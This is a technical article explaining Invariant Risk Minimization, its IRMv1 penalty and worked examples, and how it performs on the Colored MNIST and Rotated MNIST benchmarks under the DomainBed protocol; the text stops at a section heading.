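# Invariant Risk Minimization and its limits on rotated MNIST

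## Training on several environments and the two digit benchmarks

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) in a paper of the same name. IRM trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources and aims to make it disregard patterns whose strength varies between them, so that the model also works on a source absent from training. Two common tests for such methods use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Colored MNIST tints the digits so that colour gives a misleading hint about the answer, and Rotated MNIST turns them by different angles. IRM beats ordinary training by a wide margin on the coloured digits, but does about as well or slightly worse on the rotated ones.

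### Cows, camels and environments

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs happen to show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the classifier can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

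The link between landscape and label here is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The animal's shape would have been the better feature to rely on, but you can't tell this from a single set of photographs, because both features predict the label there.

A second set of photographs helps show which relations are stable. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those photographed in another. The link between cows and grass differs in strength between the two countries, while a cow has the same shape in both. Each set is an *environment* (many papers write "domain"), meaning data collected for the same task from a particular source or under particular conditions. Practitioners usually shuffle environments together, which destroys the evidence about which relations are stable. This happened with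 MNIST. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and they were mixed so that MNIST's training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers.

In symbols, environment $e$ supplies pairs of an input and a label from a distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there, for some measure of error $\ell$:

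$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the data from all the training environments and minimises the average loss over the pool. That is a sound policy if future data will come from the same distribution as the pool. Arjovsky and colleagues aim at something more demanding, the *worst-case risk* over environments:

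$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and every related environment that could arise, including ones from which nobody has data. One hypothetical member given in "Invariant Risk Minimization" is a world with the Sun switched off. A classifier that relies on the landscape has low risk in both countries above but a very high worst-case risk, because $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes a country whose cows live on beaches.

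Nobody can compute this maximum, because there is no data from most of the environments in the set. Taking the maximum over the training environments alone doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a predictor that minimises the largest training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Minimising the largest risk therefore amounts to ERM with different weights on the training environments, and grass is a useful clue in all of them. To do better, a method has to assume that something stays the same between the training environments and those where the predictor will be used.

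IRM applies that assumption to the model's *representation*, the features it computes from an input before the final classifier. The predictor is $f = w \circ \Phi$, where $\Phi$ turns an image into features and $w$ turns those features into a label. In a neural network, $w$ can be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it. The goal of IRM is to find a $\Phi$ for which the same $w$ is optimal in every training environment.

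### How environments can differ

Any joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, so a new environment can differ in either factor. If only $P(X)$ changes, the difference is a *covariate shift*. For example, the new photographs look different, but people would still give any particular photograph the same label. Covariate shift can still be very hard to handle. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that, without some prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on inputs outside the range of the training data. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the best guess for the same input is different in the new environment.

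A finer distinction, and one that suits the digit datasets better, comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. They separate the features that determine the label from the features that do not, and consider only the second kind. Let $p$ be the distribution in the training environment and $q$ the distribution in the test environment. Some values $z$ of these features occur in only one of the two environments; call that set $\mathcal{S}$. The remaining values occur in both; call that set $\mathcal{T}$. Then

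$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

*Diversity shift* measures how much of the data has feature values that the other environment lacks. *Correlation shift* measures how differently the shared values relate to the labels. Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. The definition assumes that each label is as common in one environment as in the other.

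The irrelevant features in a real dataset are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate diversity shift and correlation shift. They train a network to predict which environment a labelled example came from, then estimate the density of the features it learns in each environment. They count regions where the product of the two densities is close to zero towards diversity shift, and all other regions towards correlation shift.

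### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST as a digit version of the cows and camels. The task has two classes. For each image the recipe runs:

1. Give the image a preliminary label from its shape: 0 for the digits 0–4, and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then swap it for the other colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

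The whole design depends on the label flips in step 2. Because of them, a classifier that reads the shape perfectly is right only 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts the label better than shape does throughout training, but much worse at test. The last column of the table follows from the recipe by Bayes' rule, assuming the two classes are equally common.

| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | Chance that a red 7 has label 1 |
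|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first | 80% | 75% | 92% |
| Training, second | 90% | 75% | 96% |
| Test | 10% | 75% | 25% |

So the same red 7 nearly always belongs to class 1 in training and usually belongs to class 0 at test. This is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so it is not covariate shift.

By Ye and colleagues' definitions, this is a correlation shift. Red and green each appear on about half the images in every environment, so the diversity shift in colour is zero. The probability of each label given a colour changes by 0.8 between the second training environment and the test environment, and the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.8. For the first training environment it gives 0.7. When Ye and colleagues ran their estimator on a variant with a single training environment and colour swaps of 0.1 and 0.9, it returned a correlation shift of 0.67, which is low but roughly right, and a diversity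 shift of 0.00. They also tried keeping the link between colour and digit unchanged and adding blue, a colour absent from training, to the test digits. The estimator then returned a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of 0.00.

### Rotated MNIST and its versions

Rotated MNIST keeps all ten digit classes and flips no labels. Each environment contains digits rotated by one fixed angle, and the test environment uses an angle absent from training. Several datasets go by this name, and accuracies measured on one do not apply to another.

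Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues introduced the original rotated MNIST in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (2015). They picked 1,000 digits at random from the MNIST training set, 100 from each class, and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels. They then made five copies of the set, rotated counterclockwise by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. With the upright set, this gives six environments, each containing the same 1,000 digits. They reused the same digits because their method trains a network to redraw a digit at one angle from the same digit at another. Because the environments share digits, every test digit has already appeared in training at other angles.

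Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, changed this for DomainBed, their software testbed for comparing methods on unseen environments under identical conditions. They divide all 70,000 MNIST digits, at the usual 28 × 28 pixels, evenly among the six angles, so that no digit appears twice. They argue that reusing the same digits amounts to leaking test data, and that limiting training to 1,000 digits makes the task artificially harder. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also divides 70,000 digits among these angles, and reports 11,666 images per angle, but it uses them to study domain adaptation. Each test is on one angle other than upright, and the training data are labelled upright digits and unlabelled digits at the test angle.

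Another version adds a seventh angle, 90°, and holds out 0° and 90° together as the test set. Like the 2015 original, it rotates the same base images to every angle. Training uses the five angles in between, or in harder variants only 30°, 45° and 60°, or only 30° and 45°. Both test angles always lie outside the range of the training angles, and the gap widens as training angles are removed. In the six-angle versions, a held-out angle lies outside the training range only if it is 0° or 75°.

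All of these differ from an older dataset of randomly rotated digits, in which each digit is rotated by its own random angle and the results are mixed into ordinary training and test sets. That dataset has no environments for an invariance method to compare, so error rates on it are not evidence about IRM.

Ye and colleagues do not include Rotated MNIST among their benchmarks, but their definitions apply to it. If the rotation angle is the irrelevant feature, no angle occurs in both training and test, so every value falls in $\mathcal{S}$. The diversity shift is then 1, the largest possible, and the correlation shift is 0. For real digits, 1 is an upper bound, because people slant their handwriting and Ghifary and colleagues note that their "0°" images are not perfectly upright, so neighbouring environments overlap a little. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make much the same distinction between Colored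 MNIST and Rotated MNIST. In Colored MNIST the environment affects how images map to labels, while in the other datasets of their testbed, including Rotated MNIST, it changes the images but probably not that mapping.

### The DomainBed protocol

Much of the evidence on IRM comes from DomainBed, so interpreting the results requires knowing how it tests methods. The conference version by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) covers fourteen methods on seven image datasets, including the two digit datasets. For each dataset, it trains on all environments but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until every environment has been held out.

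For Colored MNIST this departs from the original design. The reversed environment, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, is the test set in only one case out of three. In the other two it is part of the training data, and the test set is one in which colour is a good clue. An average over the three therefore mixes quite different problems. (The dataset description in DomainBed also gives 0.3 for one environment where the original has 0.2. The results tables label that environment 0.2 or +80%, in line with the original.)

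Every method has settings that must be fixed before training, such as the learning rate or, for IRM, the weight on its invariance penalty. For each method and each test environment, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings and trains a model with each. IRM's penalty weight ranges from 0.1 to 100,000. At the low end IRM is close to plain ERM, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most methods in the testbed behave like ERM under some combination of settings. If a method ties with ERM, the selection rule may therefore have chosen settings that largely disable it. The researchers run the entire study three times, with fresh settings, starting weights and data splits, and report the mean and its standard error. Both digit datasets use a small convolutional network and no data augmentation. Adding rotated copies of the training digits would not be allowed anyway, because the model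 would then train on the kind of variation it is tested on.

DomainBed splits each environment 80/20. It uses the larger parts for training and final scoring, and the smaller parts to choose among the 20 models. It reports results under three rules for making this choice.

**Training-environment validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled small splits of the training environments. It assumes that test data will resemble training data, which is false by design on Colored MNIST when the reversed environment is held out. A model that uses only colour scores about 85% on the pooled validation data and a model that uses only shape scores about 75%, so the rule favours the colour model, which will fail on the reversed environment. Ye and colleagues avoid the rule on Colored MNIST for this reason.

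To choose settings by **leaving one training environment out**, DomainBed trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training environments, and scores each model on the environment it did not see. It then takes the settings with the best average score and retrains with them on all the training environments. This assumes that training and test environments are drawn from one common distribution over environments. Colored MNIST has only three environments. One is held out for testing and another for scoring, so each trial model trains on a single environment, and IRM has no second environment to compare it with while its settings are being judged.

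**Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small split of the test environment. This requires labelled data that a real user would not have, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that it is not a valid way to benchmark. They include it because a method with no good rule for choosing its settings may still be worth studying, though they regard such a method as incomplete. To limit the advantage of using test data, they test each combination of settings only once, after the last training step, so a run cannot be stopped early when its test accuracy happens to be high. The resulting figures can be too high because the choice uses test data, or too low because the 20 combinations tried may not include the best one.

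## What Invariant Risk Minimization asks for and how it is computed

IRM is easiest to follow on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Arjovsky and colleagues use one with three variables. In the recipe below, $N(0, v)$ stands for random noise with mean zero and variance $v$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two variables. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. The least-squares solution depends on which inputs the regression uses:

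| Inputs | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it also has by far the largest error. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20, while $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise added, so a predictor needs $X_2$ to get a low training error. ERM on the pooled data gives weights of 1/16 to $X_1$ and 15/16 to $X_2$.

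Those weights predict well only while $X_2$ tracks $Y$ and $\sigma^2$ is large. If $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1, the pooled predictor has a mean squared error of 0.88, against 0.10 for $X_1$ alone. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow an environment in which somebody sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$. The pooled predictor is then off by more than 900,000. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ predicts as well as before, and it is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk.

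### The definition

The table suggests a test for a representation: fit the best classifier on top of it separately in each environment, and see whether the answers agree. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a definition. A representation $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments if some single classifier $w$ is optimal in all of them at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

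(They use the word "classifier" for $w$ even when the task is regression.) For squared error, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best possible classifier outputs the average label given the features. The definition is then equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. The condition places no constraint on feature values that occur in only one environment. One of IRM's own authors, Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives a shorter form for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, with $E$ standing for the environment:

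$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

This condition means that once you know an example's features, knowing which environment it came from doesn't help you predict its label. On Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only the shape class meets this condition, but one that keeps only colour does not.

Passing is not enough. A representation that maps every input to the same value also passes if the average label is the same everywhere, and it is useless for prediction. IRM therefore looks for the lowest training error among the representations that pass:

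$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \text{ being optimal on top of } \Phi \text{ in each } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The problem has two levels, because checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ satisfies the constraint would require training the best classifier on it in every environment, and repeating this for each new candidate.

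In the example, the rule that IRM should find uses the cause of $Y$ and ignores its effect. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this holds more generally. They allow an environment to alter the recipes in almost any way, as long as no variable ends up causing itself, the average of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in $Y$ stays bounded. A predictor is then invariant across all such environments exactly when it predicts from the direct causes of $Y$ alone, and exactly when it has the lowest worst-case risk. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), Arjovsky adds that this equivalence needs the full range of alterations. If only some of them can occur, other predictors are invariant too.

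### From a constraint to a penalty

Neural networks train by gradient descent on a single number, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \right]$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The rest of the derivation is a search for a $\mathbb{D}$ that gradient descent can handle. It starts with the case where $w$ is a linear regression on the features, because the best $w$ then has a formula:

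$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right]$$

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and this optimum. It turns out to be a bad one. Take $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and set $w = (1, 0)$, the correct classifier. The right answer is $c = 0$. For any other $c$, the regression can undo the shrinking of $X_2$ by dividing its second weight by $c$, so that weight grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ the squared distance is

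$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}} = \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{c^2}\right) \text{ for } c \neq 0, \qquad \mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}} = 0 \text{ for } c = 0$$

The penalty grows very large near the right answer but is zero exactly at it. Gradient descent would therefore move away from that answer, towards larger $c$ and more use of $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$. With these numbers it levels off at 0.83 instead, but it still falls as $c$ grows. Adding heavy regularisation to the regression did not fix the problem.

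The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying through by the matrix removes it and gives

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right] \right\|^2$$

$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ measures how far $w$ is from satisfying the normal equations, the linear equations that every least-squares solution satisfies. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, which is $100c^2$ in one environment and $400c^2$ in the other. Both are smooth parabolas with their minimum at $c = 0$.

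Training can still reduce the penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ to a quarter, so repeating this rescaling could push the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$. This loses no generality in principle, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. One permissible choice is $w = (1, 0, \ldots, 0)$, which makes the prediction depend only on the first feature. A single feature with $w$ fixed at 1.0 is therefore enough. The whole network becomes $\Phi$, its output is the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy that multiplies the output by one.

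It may seem odd that a fixed number can reveal anything about invariance. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it can. Let $v$ be the vector of weights on the inputs. Some linear representation elicits $v$ as an invariant predictor if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e$$

which means that, in every environment, the error is already as low as it can get by scaling all of $v$ up or down. In the three-variable example the condition becomes

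$$\sigma^2\left[(v_1 + v_2)^2 + v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\right] + v_2^2 = 0$$

This has to hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, so the bracket and $v_2^2$ must each be zero. That leaves the correct solution, $(1, 0)$, and $(0, 0)$, which always predicts zero. Minimizing the error term selects $(1, 0)$, because the errors of the two environments add up to 30 for $(1, 0)$ and 60 for $(0, 0)$. With only one environment, a whole ellipse of solutions satisfies the condition. Ordinary least squares on both inputs lies on that ellipse, so IRM would still use $X_2$.

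The last step drops the restriction to squared error. For squared error, the expression inside $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is half the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. Other losses have such a gradient too, and for a convex loss such as cross-entropy it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal among linear classifiers. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

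### Training with IRMv1

In a two-class problem, the network outputs one number $h$, the logit, and the sigmoid function $s$ turns it into a probability $s(h)$ that the label is 1. The gradient in the penalty is $\mathbb{E}[(s(h) - Y)\,h]$. It is zero when multiplying all the logits by a constant would not lower the loss, which roughly means that the network is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. A network that relies only on colour can't make the gradient zero in both training environments of Colored MNIST, because the confidence that suits 80% agreement between colour and label is too low for 90%. With more than two classes, the dummy multiplies all the outputs.

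Training uses small random batches, which creates a difficulty with the square. A batch gives a noisy estimate $\hat{g}$ of the true gradient $g$, and the average of $\hat{g}^2$ is $g^2$ plus the variance of the noise. Squaring the estimate would therefore penalise noise as well as lack of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two separate batches $i$ and $j$ from the same environment and multiply their gradients. The noise in the two batches is independent, so

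$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}_i\, \hat{g}_j] = g^2$$

On a single training step the product can come out negative, even though a squared gradient never is. Their sample code does the following at each step:

1. For each environment, compute the loss on every example, with the network's output multiplied by the dummy.
2. Split the examples into two halves, average the loss over each half, and differentiate both averages with respect to the dummy.
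3. Multiply the two derivatives. The product is that environment's penalty.
4. Add up the errors and the penalties over all environments, and update $\Phi$ by gradient descent.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dummy is not trainable and that the penalty acts only through the parameters of $\Phi$.

At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ERM. As $\lambda$ tends to infinity, its solutions for linear $w$ tend to solutions of the constrained problem. Values in between give a compromise, and the three-variable example shows how large $\lambda$ may have to be to get close to the invariant predictor. The pooled predictor has a total error of 1.9, against 30 for the invariant one, and a total penalty of 0.69. For any $\lambda$ below about 41, the pooled predictor therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant one. Above that value,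 the best predictor still uses both inputs. It gives $X_2$ a weight of roughly 0.5 at $\lambda = 100$, 0.1 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and 0.03 at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$. The sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

### Worst-case training and distribution matching

Several other methods also use data from more than one environment. They end up in different places on the three-variable example:

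| Method | What it looks for | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Lowest average error | Weights 1/16 and 15/16 |
| Worst-case training | Lowest error in the worst training environment | Weights 1/21 and 20/21 |
| Distribution matching | Features with the same distribution everywhere | No usable linear feature |
| Invariant causal prediction | Inputs with the same regression and residuals everywhere | Rejects every set of inputs |
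| IRM | Features with the same optimal classifier everywhere | Weights 1 and 0 |

For any linear predictor, the error at $\sigma^2 = 20$ is at least as large as the error at $\sigma^2 = 10$. The quieter environment therefore has no effect on worst-case training, which returns the least-squares solution for the noisier one and puts slightly more weight on $X_2$ than ERM does. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's error can keep noisy environments from dominating. If the baseline is the variance of $Y$, the result is the least-squares solution for $\sigma^2 = 10$, which still puts 10/11 of the weight on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues describe worst-case training as interpolation and IRM as extrapolation. Worst-case training gives a predictor that works for noise levels between those seen in training, and IRM is meant to give one that also works outside that range.

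Group DRO, a closely related method, minimises error on the group of examples where the model does worst, such as cows on sand. Grunenwald and colleagues note that someone must first label the relevant groups. IRM needs environments in which the shortcut's strength differs, but nobody has to name the shortcut.

Distribution matching, a technique from domain adaptation, learns features whose distribution is the same in every environment. In the example, any nonzero feature $aX_1 + bX_2$ has a larger variance when $\sigma^2$ is 20, so the only linear feature that matches is the constant zero. Arjovsky gives a variant in which $X_1$ has the same distribution everywhere and only the strength of the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ varies. Matching should succeed there, because it discards $X_2$ and keeps $X_1$, but it fails if the mean of $X_1$ also changes between environments.

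Matching can do harm when class proportions change. Suppose half of the examples are positive in the first environment and 90% in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that is always right in the first environment then labels half of the second environment's examples positive, and it can be right on at most 60% of them. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20%, but the half labelled positive can all be correct, and so can a fifth of the rest.)

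Stricter matching compares the distribution of features within each class. Arjovsky and colleagues grant that this could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, since digit shapes and class proportions are the same in all its environments, but it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments. Plain matching equalises $P(\Phi(X))$ and class-wise matching equalises $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$, while IRM equalises $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$, which a predictor uses.

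### Invariant causal prediction

IRM's direct ancestor is a method for finding the causes of a variable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some set of inputs $S$ predicts $Y$ by the same linear rule in every environment:

$$Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

The weights $\gamma$ are zero outside $S$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the inputs in $S$ and has the same distribution in every environment. If there are no hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as no environment interferes with $Y$ itself. The method then has three steps:

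1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail at a chosen significance level $\alpha$.
3. Report the inputs that appear in every surviving subset.

One of their illustrations comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset fails. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, they found no significant difference, so the subset containing the second gene passes.

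Unlike IRM, the procedure guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every input it reports belongs to the true set. This holds because the true set is one of the subsets tested, and it survives with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. If it does, the intersection of the surviving subsets can't contain anything outside it. But the procedure is cautious, and with a single environment it reports nothing because the empty subset survives.

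On the three-variable example, the method rejects even the right regression because that regression's residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The comparison is a little unfair, since changing the noise in $Y$ counts as intervening on $Y$, which Peters and colleagues rule out in their main result. Arjovsky and colleagues allow this change because it leaves the best prediction rule the same.

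Arjovsky raises three further objections. Searching all subsets of $d$ inputs takes time of order $2^d d^3$, though Peters and colleagues suggest screening the inputs first or limiting the size of the subsets. The hypothesis tests can also reject every subset when the model is only slightly wrong, whereas IRM's penalty would still lead to an approximately invariant predictor. Most importantly for images, no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label, since the cow can stand anywhere in the frame. IRM avoids this problem by learning features instead of selecting inputs.

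Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM, ERM and invariant causal prediction on eight larger versions of the example, with ten-dimensional $X_1$ and $X_2$ and three training environments. In some versions a hidden variable influenced all the others, and in some a rotation scrambled the inputs, so no single input was a cause. IRM recovered the true weights most accurately in all eight, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the inputs, including true causes. All eight versions are linear, the case that the penalty's derivation covers best.

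### Limits the authors stated themselves

Fixing a linear classifier weakens the test for invariance. A network that outputs zero for every input has zero penalty on any data, even though another constant would predict better if the average label is not zero. The error term normally rules out this network, but Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether other non-invariant predictors can keep both terms low. Allowing nonlinear classifiers would make the test stricter, but the risk would generally no longer be convex in $w$, so a zero gradient would not show that $w$ is optimal. They call designing a penalty for that case a completely open problem.

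The model also has to be flexible enough to express the invariant rule. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is normally distributed around zero with a variance that depends on the environment, the only invariant linear predictor is zero, even though $X$ alone causes $Y$. For models with too little capacity, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty and falling back on ERM.

The objective is not convex, so the result depends on where training starts, even in the three-variable example. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, gradient descent can get stuck in local minima close to $(0, 0)$, where the total error is still about 60. Looking back in 2026, Lopez-Paz adds that each label supplies only a few bits of information, which leaves the invariant mechanism badly underdetermined. He also concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited.

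The theory is weakest for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments. They could not show that the corresponding condition normally holds for nonlinear models. The linear theorem requires more environments as the model grows, but two were often enough in their experiments, including those on the coloured digits.

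## The coloured-digit experiments

In their main image test, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training environments of Colored MNIST and tested them on the environment with reversed colours. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs of each method, in per cent.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
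| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Perfect use of shape (theoretical) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (theoretical) | 50 | 50 |

The greyscale network receives no colour information, so its score shows what this kind of network can achieve from shape alone. IRM's test accuracy is about 50 points higher than ERM's and 6 points lower than the greyscale network's.

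A model that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test. ERM does a little better on both, by 2.4 points in training. Because the label flips are random, no rule based only on a digit's shape class and colour can exceed 85% over the two training environments, so the extra training points must come from memorising particular images. The extra points at test suggest that the network sometimes follows shape when shape and colour disagree.

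IRM's accuracy drops by 3.9 points between training and test. The greyscale network loses only half a point, so the IRM network probably still uses colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues found the same by plotting how often the label is 1 for each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant model. IRM's curves lie closer together than ERM's, but they separate at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because there are few examples there.

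Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) reproduced the result with the original settings in *Fishr*, measuring test accuracy of 14.0% for ERM and 65.6% for IRM. When they removed the colour from the digits, the same ERM network scored 71.0% and the IRM network 66.1%. Ordinary training had therefore taught the network to read shapes quite well, but it relied on colour instead whenever colour was present.

### The penalty worked by hand

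The task is simple enough to calculate what IRMv1 should prefer. Take a rule that looks only at colour and outputs the logit $+m$ for red and $-m$ for green. In an environment where colour agrees with the label with probability $p$, its logistic loss is

$$R = p \ln(1 + e^{-m}) + (1-p)\ln(1 + e^{m})$$

and the derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy classifier is

$$g = m\,(s(m) - p)$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function. Unless $m$ is zero, the derivative vanishes only if the rule's confidence $s(m)$ equals $p$, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other.

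The colour rule with the lowest pooled loss has a confidence of 0.85, halfway between the two environments' colour-label agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.9, which gives $m = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. The derivative of its loss with respect to the classifier's scale is $+0.087$ in the first environment and $-0.087$ in the second, so the penalty, which is the square of that derivative, is about 0.0075 in each.

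The same formula applies to a rule that uses only shape, with $p = 0.75$ in both environments. Setting $m = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ gives a confidence of exactly 0.75, so the penalty is zero. But the loss is higher, because shape predicts the training labels less well than colour does. The table's figures are totals over the two training environments. It also includes a constant rule that always outputs zero, and the rule that best combines shape and colour on the pooled data, which is what ERM would learn if it couldn't memorise images.

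| Rule | Total loss | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.386 | 0 |
| Shape only | 1.125 | 0 |
| Colour only | 0.845 | 0.0150 |
| Shape and colour, best on pooled data | 0.709 | 0.0067 |

The shape rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour rule once the penalty on colour outweighs its advantage in loss:

$$\lambda > \frac{1.125 - 0.845}{0.0150} \approx 19$$

The combined rule has a lower loss and a lower penalty than the colour rule, so a larger $\lambda$, above about 62, is needed for the shape rule to have a lower objective than the combined rule.

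IRMv1 can also produce a compromise. Among rules that add a score for shape to a score for colour, the best one follows colour whenever the two disagree if $\lambda$ is below about 22. Above that value, the best rule follows shape and is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment. Colour still affects its confidence, but the colour score shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

In practice, the weight was far larger. According to Ramé and colleagues, a random search over 50 trials selected the original settings, including $\lambda \approx 91{,}257$. At that weight, the best rule has a shape score of 1.10 and a colour score of only 0.002. The calculation assumes perfect shape reading, unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the best solution. Real training meets none of these assumptions, so the figure of 22 does not indicate which weight will work for a network. The calculation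 does show that the two training environments contain enough information to reject colour.

### Why a large weight can stop the network learning

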